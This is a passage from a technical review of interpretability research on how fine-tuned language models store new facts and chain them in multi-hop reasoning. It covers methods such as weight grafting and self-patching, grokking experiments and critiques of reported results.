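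$$\mathrm{Imp}_C = R - R[y_C \leftarrow y^*_C].$$

An upstream component should matter more once the later layers contain the new fact. Its score is therefore its importance when the later layers have their new weights, minus its importance when they have their old ones:

$$U_C = \mathrm{Imp}_C[W_{\text{late}} \leftarrow W'_{\text{late}}] - \mathrm{Imp}_C.$$

#### A worked example

A hypothetical network has three components in a row, A, B and C. A outputs 1 when the input is "John Doe", and its average output is 0. B multiplies A's output by a weight, which fine-tuning changes from 0 to 2. C multiplies B's output by 1.5, and the result is the score for "Japanese". Nineteen other languages always score 0.

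Before fine-tuning, C outputs 0, so Japanese has a probability of 1/20 and the reward is $\ln(1/20) = -3.00$. After fine-tuning, C outputs 3, the probability is $e^3/(e^3+19)$, or 51%, and the reward is $-0.67$.

Giving B its new weight raises the reward by 2.33, so $I_B = 2.33$. Feeding C its new input of 2 also raises it by 2.33, so $D_C = 2.33$. Replacing A's output with 0 doesn't change the reward while B's weight is 0, but lowers it by 2.33 once that weight is 2, so $U_A = 2.33$. The other scores are zero. The three nonzero scores are equal because the chain fails if any part is missing, so they aren't shares of the improvement and adding them makes no sense.

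#### The first-order approximation

A separate run for every component at every position would take a long time, so Feng and colleagues estimate the scores from gradients:

$$I_C \approx \frac{\partial R}{\partial W_C}\,(W'_C - W_C), \qquad D_C \approx \frac{\partial R}{\partial y_C}\,\big(f_C(z'_C, W_C) - y_C\big),$$

$$U_C \approx \left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial y_C}[W_{\text{late}} \leftarrow W'_{\text{late}}] - \frac{\partial R}{\partial y_C}\right)(y_C - y^*_C).$$

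One forward and one backward pass through the pretrained model then give the informative scores of all components at once.

In the invented network, the estimates are 2.85 for B and C but 1.46 for A. The estimates for B and C use the gradient before fine-tuning, which overstates the gain because the gain slows as the probability rises. The estimate for A uses the gradient after fine-tuning, which is about half as steep.

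Feng and colleagues expect the three kinds of score to be comparable in size, because all three come from the same quantity. Let $q = \partial R/\partial y_C$ be the effect on the reward of a small change in the component's output. The component's importance is then roughly $q\,(y_C - y^*_C)$, and by the product rule a small change in the model's weights alters it by

$$\delta q\,(y_C - y^*_C) \;+\; q\,\frac{\partial f_C}{\partial W_C}\,\delta W_C \;+\; q\,\frac{\partial f_C}{\partial z_C}\,\delta z_C.$$

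So fine-tuning can make a component more important by changing how the rest of the network uses its output, by changing its own weights, or by changing its input. The terms for the second and third changes are the informative and downstream estimates. The $\delta q$ term is close but not identical to the upstream estimate, and Feng and colleagues compute it instead because it needs far fewer passes through the model. The argument holds for small changes. When an answer goes from 5% to 51%, as in the invented network, two equally important components can get scores that differ by a factor of two.

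The scores also work best when the chain contains only one new fact. If both facts are new, giving one component its fine-tuned weights still leaves the other fact missing, so the reward hardly rises and neither fact shows up in the informative scores. The method would therefore probably fail to locate the facts in chains like the one about Russ and Hay.

### Where the scores located the facts

The scores for OLMo-7b suggest that it retrieves the two facts one after the other. The table shows which kind of score was high in each place.

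| Place | New fact is the first link | New fact is the second link |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs in the early-middle layers (first 24), at the name or landmark | Informative | Upstream |
| MLPs in the late layers (last 8), at the last token of the question | Downstream | Informative |

The same parts of the network perform the same lookup in both datasets, and only their roles change. (One figure caption in the paper puts the second lookup in the early-middle layers, but the main text and the later freezing experiment both put it in the late ones.)

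Biran and colleagues could read the answer early in pretrained models, but the layers that made it the top prediction came later. This makes the depth of the last 8 layers less surprising.

In both datasets, some late attention heads at the last token also had high informative scores. If heads also store facts, an experiment that edits or resets only MLPs can miss part of what the model learned.

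Feng and colleagues also found stored information at both tokens of a name, whereas earlier studies had pointed to the last token. I suspect the dataset contributed to this result. The model processes "Grace" before "Miller", so anything it retrieves at "Grace" depends on the first name alone. No two of the 20 people in the dataset share a first name, so "Grace" was enough to identify the city. In a dataset with several Graces, most of the storage might move to the surname.

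Dai and colleagues found further evidence that the head entity's tokens matter most. When they copied vectors between layers to repair wrong answers, the average success rate was 64% at the head entity, 40% at the end of the question and 14% at a random position. They also tested questions that need no downstream lookup. Models that had memorised which gene carries each of two drugs had to name the gene that carries both. Accuracy on such biomedical questions was 77–87%, far higher than on chains. The model has already memorised the answer, so no component has to use it to look up another fact. But this also means that a model can often answer correctly by recalling just one of the facts.

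The scores themselves are rough estimates, averaged over 20 questions in one model, and I would give them little weight without the freezing experiment.

### How a model could learn to use stored facts

When a model trains on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", it only has to predict "Tokyo". It doesn't have to store the fact in a form that its other components can use, yet OLMo-7b did. Feng and colleagues suggest that those components had learned during pretraining to use facts in whatever form training normally stores them.

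Suppose a model has already learned that a footballer lives in Madrid, and then trains on a sentence stating that people in the footballer's city speak Spanish. It can either memorise the new sentence or strengthen components that take the stored "Madrid" and output "Spanish", which will then work for anyone else who lives in Madrid. If the sentence about Spanish comes first, the model has no stored fact to use and can only memorise the sentence.

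#### Changing the order of the training data

This hypothesis predicts that models will learn to use facts only if they learn the facts before the implications. To test it, Feng and colleagues trained OLMo-7b further on two invented relations, "dax" and "wug". They assigned a random animal to each of 20 cities, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger".

Feng and colleagues trained the model on facts and implications about 80 people in one of three orders: facts first, implications first, or both shuffled together. Each sentence appeared eight times whatever the order. They then fine-tuned the model on the "dax" facts for 20 new people, using the same cities, and tested whether it could infer their animals.

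The model learned the training sentences in all three orders, but it did much worse on the new people's animals when the implications came first. The sentences were the same each time, so their content can't explain the difference.

Recency might explain why the implications-first model generalised worse. The facts-first model had just been trained to name animals, while the implications-first model had spent the second half of its training naming only cities. A useful control would train a model on the facts, then the implications, then the facts again. The hypothesis predicts that this model would generalise well, but if recency is the explanation, it should do about as badly as the implications-first model.

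The implications-first model improved a little on the new people's animals as it learned their cities. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of a second mechanism, which they haven't identified. They also repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B. In these models, facts-first training did better than implications-first training in some settings, but in others the two did about equally well, and both led to some generalisation. Results depended heavily on the learning rate and the number of epochs, although OLMo-7b showed the predicted pattern in most settings.

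#### Grafting the ability onto another model

If the facts-first model learns the facts in the first half of its training and learns to use them in the second, the weight change from the second half should contain the ability to use facts. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding that weight change to a different model:

1. Train a model on the facts, giving weights $W_F$.
2. Continue training it on the implications, giving $W_{F,I}$.
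3. Train another copy of the original model on counterfactual facts, which assign the same 80 people to different cities, giving $W_{F'}$.
4. Add the weight change from step 2 to this second model:

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,I} - W_F).$$

(Dynamic weight grafting, a different method, swaps weights while a model is processing a prompt.)

Suppose Grace Miller's city is Tokyo in the original facts and Paris in the counterfactual ones, and that Tokyo's animal is the tiger and Paris's is the zebra. If step 2 taught the model only that Grace Miller goes with the tiger, the grafted model should still answer "tiger". If step 2 taught the model to get from a person's city to the city's animal, the grafted model should answer "zebra".

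For the control, Feng and colleagues used the weight change from training the original model only on the implications. The table gives mean ranks among the 20 animals or cities, where chance would give 9.5.

| Model | Counterfactual implications ("zebra") | Original implications ("tiger") | Counterfactual facts ("Paris") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual facts only | 9.13 | 8.55 | 0.00 |
| With the graft | 1.13 | 3.30 | 0.10 |
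| With the control graft | 8.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

This is the best evidence for the hypothesis. Both grafts came from training on the same implications, but only one of the models already knew the facts behind them. The model that didn't know them memorised each person's animal, while the other learned something that also worked when the people lived in different cities. It did some memorising too, or the original animals would have ranked much lower than 3.30. With suitable settings, the three other models could also predict the counterfactual animals after grafting, but their grafts also carried over the original animals, so they probably relied more on memorising.

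It is less clear which components the graft changed. The hypothesis implies that they should be the downstream ones, so Feng and colleagues compared each component's informative score for the graft with its downstream score when the grafted model learned new facts. The scores were positively correlated, but $r^2$ was only 0.10 for MLPs and 0.07 for attention heads, so either score explains at most a tenth of the variation in the other. Noise in the estimates could account for some of the mismatch. Still, the grafting experiment is much better evidence that the model learned a reusable ability than that the ability lies in the downstream components.

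#### Which known facts a model can build on

Mehri and Schütze studied a similar kind of learning with real facts. They took relations that models already knew, such as the continent of each place, and replaced every answer with a random word, such as "crab" for Europe. They fine-tuned 11 models on some of the new pairs, such as Paris and "crab", without explaining the rule, then tested whether the models would also pair Munich with "crab".

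As in the facts-first condition, the models already knew the underlying facts when they trained on the implications. All of them learned the training pairs perfectly, but their generalisation varied a lot across the 70 relations. The best predictor of generalisation was how accurately a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, could read the original answer from the model's vector for the subject before fine-tuning. Within each model, the probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87–0.92 with generalisation. The model's own ability to recall the original answers had a correlation of 0.63–0.74, which fell to 0.40–0.58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy.

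The probe also partly predicted the models' mistakes. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled. The pretrained model's own top three accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

So a model may not learn to use a fact it knows unless the fact is stored in a form that other components can easily read. The probe could use whichever layer worked best, so these results are about the form of the stored fact, not its depth. They are also only correlations, since the experiment didn't test whether making a relation easier to read improves generalisation.

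Training a model to use some facts can help it use others. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained transformers on synthetic text. The models learned facts about the subjects in the text, but couldn't infer from examples in a prompt which kind of fact to recall. They became able to do this for all subjects after fine-tuning on other tasks that required implicit inference and covered only some of the subjects. This fits the idea that models can first learn facts and later learn a general way to use them, though it wasn't pure out-of-context reasoning because the prompts contained examples.

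In Feng and colleagues' theory, ordinary training determines how a model stores a fact, and the other components adapt. Researchers can also change how the model stores the fact. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) trained a second network to modify the gradients so that each update would help the model answer multi-hop questions about the new fact. This almost doubled accuracy on hard questions whose answers the new fact didn't state. The advantage was much smaller for entities and relations that the second network hadn't trained on, so the rules it had learned for storing facts were only partly general.

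### Simpler explanations

Some kinds of out-of-context reasoning may need only a very simple mechanism. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several such tasks. In one, the model learned distances between "City 12345" and other cities, then had to identify City 12345. In another, it learned to choose risky options, then had to describe its own attitude to risk.

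Fine-tuning a single layer often worked at least as well as fine-tuning all of them. The layer had learned to add almost the same vector to every token, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Training one such *steering vector* directly also worked. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector activates a concept the model already has, and that existing circuits then use that concept.

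This resembles a first-hop implication, in which the new weights supply "Tokyo" and later layers use it. The best layer for the Tokyo task was layer 15, and late layers did badly on a task about identifying mathematical functions. But one constant vector can't store 20 different facts, because the weights must respond to the name, producing Tokyo for Grace Miller and Paris for Ethan Parker. In the city and function tasks, the vector didn't have to respond to the name because the researchers added it only at the codename.

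#### One lookup instead of two

Alternatively, training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" might directly raise the probability the model assigns to "John Doe speaks Japanese", without the model ever doing a second lookup.

Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, found that models' predictions for related prompts are correlated. They fitted a linear map from a model's scores for cities after "X lives in the city of" to its scores for countries after "X lives in the country of". On new values of X, the predicted and actual country scores had a correlation of 0.89. For prompts about a person's job as chief executive and their company, the correlation was only 0.55.

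After fine-tuning on new facts, LLaMA 3.2 3B gave the right country 54% of the time when it had learned someone's city, against 0.8% by chance. Its success rate from chief executive to company was only 4%. A strong correlation wasn't enough, because the map also had to connect the right answers. The map's weight from Indianapolis to India was higher than its weight from Indianapolis to the USA, and a model that learned that someone lived in Indianapolis placed them in India.

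Peng and colleagues reproduced the effect without a deep network. They replaced all of LLaMA 3's intermediate layers with an average of the word embeddings and a single feedforward network, which they trained on paired sentences about cities and countries. After learning new people's cities, the modified model gave the right country 98% of the time. When they scrambled which country went with which city, accuracy fell to 23%. A network this shallow has no early or late layers, so this kind of implication doesn't require storing facts at different depths. But the network trained for 2,000 epochs on the new facts, compared with 8 for OLMo-7b, and a full transformer may work differently.

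Huang and colleagues also explain these implications as direct associations. They fine-tuned five models on where every person in a dataset lived and what language a fifth of them spoke, then tested the models on the languages of the rest. They did the same with unrelated facts, such as country and programming language. For example, they tested whether a model trained on several people who live in France and code in Java would predict that Raul, who also lives in France, codes in Java.

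The models often ranked the right answer near the top of ten options. Ranks started at 0, so random ordering would give a mean rank of 4.5. The mean ranks were 0.00–0.13 for real pairs of cities and languages, 0.17–1.28 for sports and music, and 0.82–1.84 for professions and colours. The last result is weaker than it looks, because five of the ten options were professions, and a model that knew only that the answer was a colour would have a mean rank of 2.0.

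Their theory explains how a model can learn such links from a few examples. Suppose a one-layer attention model scores each answer for each person with a matrix. In this simplified version, the rows are "Paris" and "French" and the columns are Alice and Raul:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}.$$

Training has taught the model that Alice and Raul live in Paris and that Alice speaks French, but it has no data on Raul's language, the matrix entry $x$. Many values of $x$ fit the data, and gradient descent tends to find the one that makes the matrix smallest by some measure. If the model learns the matrix directly, that measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is smallest at $x = 0$, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language.

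In a real transformer, though, this matrix is the product of two others. Huang and colleagues prove that training then minimises the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which favours repeated patterns. In the example, the norm falls from 2.24 at $x = 0$ to its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, so the model predicts that Raul speaks French.

More generally, suppose that for each city the training data includes the language of $m_{\text{train}}$ people but not of another $m_{\text{test}}$. If training fits every known answer with a margin of at least 1, the right language for the others beats every alternative by at least

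$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\, 1\right\}.$$

With 4 people in the first group and 16 in the second, this is 0.5. The proof applies to both real and accidental links, so it also covers the conclusion about Java.

#### What direct links can't explain

A direct link requires the new fact and the implication to be about the same subject, as they are in first-hop implications, such as when Raul lives in Paris and speaks French. But when the new fact is that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, the question about the Senso-ji temple doesn't mention Tokyo, and the fine-tuning data doesn't mention the temple. Fine-tuning still made OLMo-7b much better at such questions. It's hard to see how the model could have improved without first recalling that the temple is in Tokyo.

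Direct links also don't explain why OLMo-7b did poorly on first-hop implications when only its late layers could change, since a direct link from Grace Miller to Japanese could presumably be in any layer. They don't obviously explain why the order of the training data mattered either, but the theorem describes a model that trains on all the data together, so it doesn't cover training in stages.

A model could use both mechanisms for first-hop implications. A direct link doesn't require the model to have learned the facts before their implications, so it might be the unidentified mechanism that let OLMo-7b generalise a little when the implications came first.

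## Tracing how fine-tuned models retrieve a new fact

The scores for OLMo-7b suggested that new weights supply a fact at the tokens of a name and at the last token of the question, but those scores were gradient estimates from 20 questions. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) tested both places directly in four other models, using datasets of about 1,000 invented film casts. Their method, *dynamic weight grafting*, runs a pretrained model and swaps in fine-tuned weights for chosen components while the model processes chosen tokens. The final version, *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, appeared at ICLR 2026.

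### Swapping weights instead of internal states

Suppose a model has learned in fine-tuning that Tom Cruise starred in a film with Josh Hartnett, and it correctly completes "Tom Cruise starred in a movie with". The model might have retrieved Hartnett while processing "Cruise", and attention then copied the result to "with". Or a late MLP might have retrieved Hartnett at "with", where the state had represented only Cruise until then.

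Activation patching has trouble distinguishing these two cases. If we copy the fine-tuned model's state at "with" from a late layer into the pretrained model, the answer becomes "Josh" in both cases, because that state contains everything earlier layers added and everything attention brought in from other tokens. Patching each layer in turn shows where the answer becomes available. But even if that happens at a particular MLP, the MLP may only have converted something already in its input.

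Fine-tuning changes both the input of an MLP, from $x$ to $x'$, and its weights, from $W$ to $W'$. Patching copies the MLP's output from the fine-tuned model, $f(x', W')$, which includes the effects of both changes. Grafting instead computes $f(x, W')$, applying the new weights to the input from the rest of the network. If the rest of the network is still pretrained and the model now produces "Josh", the missing fact must have come from the new weights in that MLP. Feng and colleagues' informative score is based on the same swap, but Nief and colleagues apply it to whole groups of components and run the model each time.

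For component $c$ at token $t$, the weights are

$$\tilde{W}_c(t) = \begin{cases} W'_c & \text{if the graft includes } c \text{ at } t, \\ W_c & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model processes the prompt one token at a time and saves what its attention heads will read later. If it switches back to its pretrained weights before "with", the attention heads there can still read the state that the fine-tuned weights produced at "Cruise". A layer uses the same weights at every position, so resetting them removes the fine-tuned changes from the whole prompt and can't separate their effect at "Cruise" from their effect at "with".

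### Enrichment and recall

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models on short articles and questions about who starred with whom. The models were Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers), Gemma 1.1 2B (18), Pythia 2.8B (32) and GPT-2 XL (48). One dataset had real actors in invented films, another had invented actors and films, and a third had real films with shuffled casts, so that its facts contradicted those the models had already learned. Results were similar on all three, and the figures here come from the first.

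In the main experiment, the graft included either all of a token's weights or none. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

| Tokens processed with fine-tuned weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Close to that of the fully fine-tuned model, in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma (100% when fully fine-tuned); much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
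| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL, which did best |
| Everything except the name and the last token | Near zero in all four |

Nief and colleagues conclude that the models can retrieve a new fact in two ways. In *enrichment*, the model adds the information while it processes the actor's name, and its existing general mechanisms can then extract the co-star. In *recall*, the model retrieves the co-star at the last token, even though it processed the name without any new weights.

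The routes are partly redundant, since either can be enough for some facts, but many facts need both. If enrichment alone worked for at most 28% of Gemma's facts, as it did in GPT-2 XL, then at least 19% needed both routes. The new weights at the last token may both retrieve facts and help the model read the information it has added to the name.

Other tokens also contribute. In every model except Gemma, using fine-tuned weights everywhere but the name worked better than using them only at the last token, and the difference was large in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL also did fairly well with fine-tuned weights everywhere except the last token, while the other models were near zero. Nief and colleagues suspect that some models also retrieve the fact at tokens between the name and the last token, but they didn't investigate this.

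In "Tom Cruise starred in a movie with", the last token is also a preposition that is part of the relation, so the model might be responding to the word instead of its position. Nief and colleagues therefore also tested a question whose answer begins "An actor named", and the last token was just as important there.

#### How strong the separate routes are

Counting the top five answers makes each route look stronger than it would in normal use. Nief and colleagues printed five randomly chosen examples of Gemma's predictions with only the last token fine-tuned. Four count as correct, but the right name came first in only one. In another, "Uta" counted as correct because it ranked fifth, with a probability of 0.8% against 90% for "John". Counting the top five is still useful because a model with mixed weights often ranks a common word like "the" first even when it has retrieved the right name.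 The measure shows that some information about the co-star reached the output, but not that the model would have answered correctly.

The separate routes also got weaker when Nief and colleagues lowered the learning rate and mixed in ordinary text to keep the models from forgetting what they knew. They were weaker again when Gemma learned from 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, although using both routes still recovered nearly all of its performance. It therefore seems well supported that the name and the last token matter most, but the percentage for each route depends on the model and training.

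### The parts of the recall route

To find out which weights retrieve the fact at the last token, Nief and colleagues needed to separate knowledge of the facts from knowledge of the task. They used the reversal curse, where a model that learns a fact in one order fails to recall it in the other. They trained one model on each pair of actors in both orders, and another on the same kinds of sentence but always with the same actor first. The second model learned how to name a co-star, but not which co-star to name when the prompt started with the other actor. They then copied parts of the first model into the second at the last token.

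In Gemma and Llama, the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers (the last four of Llama's 16) and the attention output matrices were together enough to recover most of the performance. An attention layer's output matrix turns what its heads collect into what the layer adds to the residual stream. The layer's other matrices, which determine which tokens the heads attend to and what they collect, hardly mattered once the receiving model knew the task. Leaving out the output matrices lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

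Nief and colleagues suggest that the attention output matrices learn to trigger the right lookup in the MLPs. These matrices might instead hold part of the fact, which would fit the high informative scores that Feng and colleagues found for some late attention heads. Within the MLPs, both the matrix that reads the input and the matrix that writes the output had to come from the model that had learned the facts, so fine-tuning had changed both the keys and the values of the lookup table.

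A further test combined a pretrained model, a task model that had learned the task from other actors, and a fact model that had learned the facts being tested. In the upper half of the layers at the last token, the attention output matrices and MLPs came from the fact model, and the other attention weights came from the task model. When the attention weights at the first actor's name also came from the task model, accuracy was 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. No weights that had learned the tested facts were used at the name. So fine-tuning changes how the model processes a name in ways that help it retrieve the fact later, without adding the fact at the name.

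### What the routes could mean for implications

Nief and colleagues tested only whether models could complete relations they had been trained on. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a fact retrieved through either route can support further reasoning, though the two routes lead to different predictions about this.

The recall route should be poor at supplying the first fact in a chain, because it leaves few layers for a second lookup. Enrichment could supply that fact earlier, but Nief and colleagues swapped all the layers at the name together, so they didn't show how early enrichment happens.

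Second-hop implications should depend on recall. The question names the Senso-ji temple but not Tokyo, so the model has no Tokyo token to enrich with the mayor's name. Both predictions match the results of freezing layers in OLMo-7b, but this is only suggestive because the two experiments used different models and relations.

### The Knowing–Using Gap

Dai and colleagues did test implications. They taught models pairs of facts, such as which protein is found in embryos and which drug targets that protein, and then asked which drug targets the protein found in embryos. Before training, the models could answer at most 6% of questions about the single facts. Dai and colleagues use the name *Knowing–Using Gap* for the difference between how well a model memorises such facts and how well it can chain them. The gap has two parts:

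$$\Delta A = A_{\text{mem}} - A_{\text{gen}}, \qquad \Delta T = T_{\text{gen}} - T_{\text{mem}}.$$

$\Delta A$ is the difference in accuracy at the end of training. $\Delta T$ is the number of epochs from when the model reliably recalls the facts to when it reliably answers the question that combines them.

The accuracy gap on chained questions was 92 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 87 points in the 7B version, so using a larger model helped only a little. Teaching a model more facts at once tended to widen the gap. Training every weight instead of using LoRA made models memorise the facts faster but not chain them more accurately.

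In an 8B Llama model, recall became reliable after 7.2 epochs on average and chaining after 11.8, a lag of 4.6 epochs. The lag was 1.1 epochs for questions that asked which single item two entities have in common, which don't need a second lookup. These averages exclude questions the model never learned to answer. Since models failed most of the chained questions, the 4.6-epoch lag applies only to the minority they learned, and longer training wouldn't necessarily have taught them the rest.

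#### Self-patching

Dai and colleagues copy the head entity's vector from one layer to another, a method they call *self-patching*. Unlike back-patching, it also copies vectors from earlier layers to later ones.

In another test, the vector was copied from a question about the single fact, which the model could answer, into the chained question. Copying between the same pairs of layers tended to work. This is evidence that the repairs involve the memorised fact, because the model was recalling only that fact when it produced the vector.

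The model's internal state might contain the fact and still be hard to use in other ways. If the only problem were that one layer couldn't get the fact from another, writing out the steps should solve it. For Qwen 2.5 7B, writing out the steps raised accuracy on chained questions from 12.4% to 39.0%, compared with 50.4% for the best self-patch for each question. But it lowered accuracy on the easier common-item questions from 77.4% to 39.8%. Many epochs of training on short answers had probably damaged the model's ability to write out useful reasoning, so this is a poor test of how much written steps could help.

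#### The reported recovery of 58–75%

Searching for the best pair of layers for each question inflates the results, as it does with back-patching. The control with an unrelated fact covered fewer pairs, so it doesn't fully correct for this.

An earlier version of the paper therefore also tried two fixed pairs for each model. In a 32-layer model, these copy layer 3 or layer 26 into layer 14. Dai and colleagues report that the fixed pairs recovered 58–75% of the gain from the full search. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for example, accuracy on chained questions was 7.8% without patching, 34.9% with the fixed pairs and 44.0% with the best pair, so the share recovered was

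$$\frac{34.9 - 7.8}{44.0 - 7.8} \approx 75\%.$$

These figures have problems. The scores in the paper actually range from 70% to 77%. All three Qwen models score 75% on chained questions and 77% on common-item questions, and all three Llama models score 70% and 72%. Separate measurements of six models would almost never agree this closely. The appendix also says the chained-question test had 500 questions, but five of the six scores for the fixed pairs on that test can't be proportions of 500. The revised paper replaces the fixed pairs with the extra training loss on the middle of the network. The reported recovery shouldn't count as evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

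### Storage in the wrong place or a failure of routing

Dai and colleagues call the gap a routing problem, meaning that the model holds the fact but doesn't deliver it to the layers that need it, whereas the argument from layer order is that the model stored the fact in the wrong place. In a transformer, these can be two descriptions of the same failure. If the model retrieves "Tokyo" too late to look up "Japanese", it has stored one of the facts at the wrong depth, and nothing can carry "Tokyo" back to the layer that needs it. Either storing the city earlier or sending the result back for a second pass would fix the problem.

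The two explanations differ when the layers are in a workable order and the model still fails. In that case, moving the fact shouldn't be necessary, and something else must be stopping the second lookup.

Feng and colleagues' freezing experiment is the best evidence that the layer where a fact is stored matters in its own right. Training different layers reversed which implications the model could draw, and a general inability to use new facts wouldn't explain that reversal. However, Balesni and colleagues' staged training suggests that storing a fact at a suitable depth isn't enough.

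#### Copying from early layers

The repairs that copy a vector from a late layer into the middle layers fit the idea that the model retrieves the fact too late. The repairs that copy from an early layer are harder to explain this way, because whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream should reach the middle layers without being copied, unless something removes or obscures it.

Dai and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stored the fact in the early layers as well as the late ones. But self-patching is a form of activation patching, so it can't distinguish retrieving a fact from passing it along. An early vector at the head entity may represent little more than the entity's name. Copying it into layer 14 skips the layers in between, and new weights above layer 14 might then retrieve the fact from the name. In that case, the early layers never stored the fact, and the patch worked because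 it removed interference from the skipped layers.

Dynamic weight grafting could settle this. Suppose that copying layer 3 into layer 14 repairs an answer. A researcher could repeat the copy with fine-tuned weights at every layer for the other tokens, but only up to layer 3 for the head entity. If the copy still repairs the answer, the early layers supplied the fact; otherwise, the model needed fine-tuned weights above layer 3 at the head entity.

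#### The right place with the wrong contents

Shi gives evidence of a failure that depth doesn't fully explain. After a model had learned that someone was now a citizen of Japan, Shi measured its state at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of" that person, inside a two-hop question. Shi compared this with the model's state when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence, dividing the squared distance between the two by the squared length of the second. In Qwen2.5-7B, the second lookup stops reading from the phrase around layer 24 of 28. At that layer, the median distance was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning, so the phrase's state had moved slightly further from the new country's. The distance fell to 0.16 with LEGIBLE, the training method that targets this state directly.

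The old fact also remained in the model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the state at layer 24 was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before. The model could name the new country when asked directly, but in most two-hop questions the second lookup still used a state closer to the old one.

Shi attributes the failure to the form in which the model stored the fact, but these measurements also fit an explanation in which the failure depends on token position as well as layer. Fine-tuning trains a model to produce "Japan" at the last token before the answer, which is where the recall route operates. In a two-hop question, the description of the country can come in the middle of the sentence, where the model never had to produce anything. If the model learned the new fact mainly through recall, it might never retrieve that fact at the description, and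 the state there would still reflect the old fact from pretraining.

Shi also tested the training loss that Dai and colleagues propose. If the fact only needed to move from late layers to the middle, this loss should have helped. But accuracy on first-hop implications was lower than after plain fine-tuning in all three models: 23% against 30% in Qwen2.5-7B, 25% against 30% in Qwen3-8B and 11% against 30% in Llama 3 8B. This is weaker evidence against the routing explanation than it seems, partly because the loss damaged Llama much more broadly. Llama still answered correctly on only 7% of unrelated facts, compared with 65% after plain fine-tuning. Shi was also changing facts the models already knew, one edit at a time, whereas Dai and colleagues taught them many new facts together. A new fact about an obscure protein has no strong older answer to compete with, so moving it to the middle layers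 may be enough more often.

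## Why late layers fail to use some facts in small transformers trained from scratch

A pretrained model's training data is so large that nobody can tell which facts the model has already been trained to combine. Researchers can control this by training a small transformer from scratch on invented facts and choosing which ones appear in two-hop examples, which require combining two facts. In these experiments, the model can often recall a fact perfectly but not use it as the second hop, because no training example used it that way.

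Most of these experiments follow the setup in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024; not the Wang team that studied steering vectors). Every entity and relation is a single made-up token, so the model starts with no knowledge of them. In words, two of the facts might be that Ann's boss is Ben and that Ben's hometown is Lima. For a single fact, the model is given "Ann boss" and must predict "Ben". For a two-hop question, it is given "Ann boss hometown" and must predict "Lima" without writing "Ben" first.

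Most facts (*composed facts*) also appear as links in two-hop training examples. The model sees the remaining 5% (*isolated facts*) only on their own.

### Generalisation long after memorisation

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style model. After about 14,000 steps it got over 99% of its training examples right, but it had never scored above 9.2% on new two-hop questions about composed facts. Training would normally stop there, but they continued, and accuracy on the new questions approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this late generalisation *grokking*. The model still scored zero on questions that combined two isolated facts, even after 2 million steps.

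The speed of grokking depended on the ratio of two-hop training examples to composed facts. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished memorising the training questions. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio made no real difference. Larger models needed fewer training steps but failed on the same questions.

Wang and colleagues traced how the model found its answers by replacing individual internal states with states from a slightly different question and checking whether the answer changed. After grokking, layers 1–5 retrieve "Ben" at the position of "boss", while "hometown" stays at its own position. Layers 6–8 then combine the two and retrieve "Lima". The early layers here are layers 1–5 and the late layers are 6–8, except in looped models, where the eight layers are split in half.

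The logit lens could read the bridge entity at layer 5 as soon as the model had memorised its training data. During grokking, the layer 5 state's effect on the answer grew. The model learned the first lookup quickly, but learning the second took most of its training.

Wang and colleagues think the model learns to chain facts because chaining takes less storage than memorising, even with a second copy of each fact in the late layers. With 38,000 facts to combine and 7.2 times as many two-hop examples, the model has to store at most 76,000 answers if it chains, instead of 311,600 if it memorises. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours solutions that need less storage, and stronger weight decay made grokking faster.

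The same argument explains why the late layers fail to use some facts. Storing a copy of a fact in the late layers saves space only if the fact serves as the second link in training examples that combine two facts, and isolated facts never do. When a question combined two isolated facts, layer 5 represented the bridge entity correctly, but the late layers apparently had no copy of the second fact.

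A comparison task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues taught the same kind of model attributes of different entities, such as their ages, and asked which of two entities was younger. Answering also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the model can look up both in layers 1–5 and compare them in later layers. After grokking, it succeeded even with isolated facts. The difficulty is therefore specific to using one fact to look up another.

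### Which of the two facts causes the failure

Since the failing questions combined two isolated facts, either one could have been to blame. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested all four combinations of composed and isolated facts. Zili Zhang, Yilin Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. (They are a different group from Zhang, Li and Wu, who compared direct statements with indirect references.)

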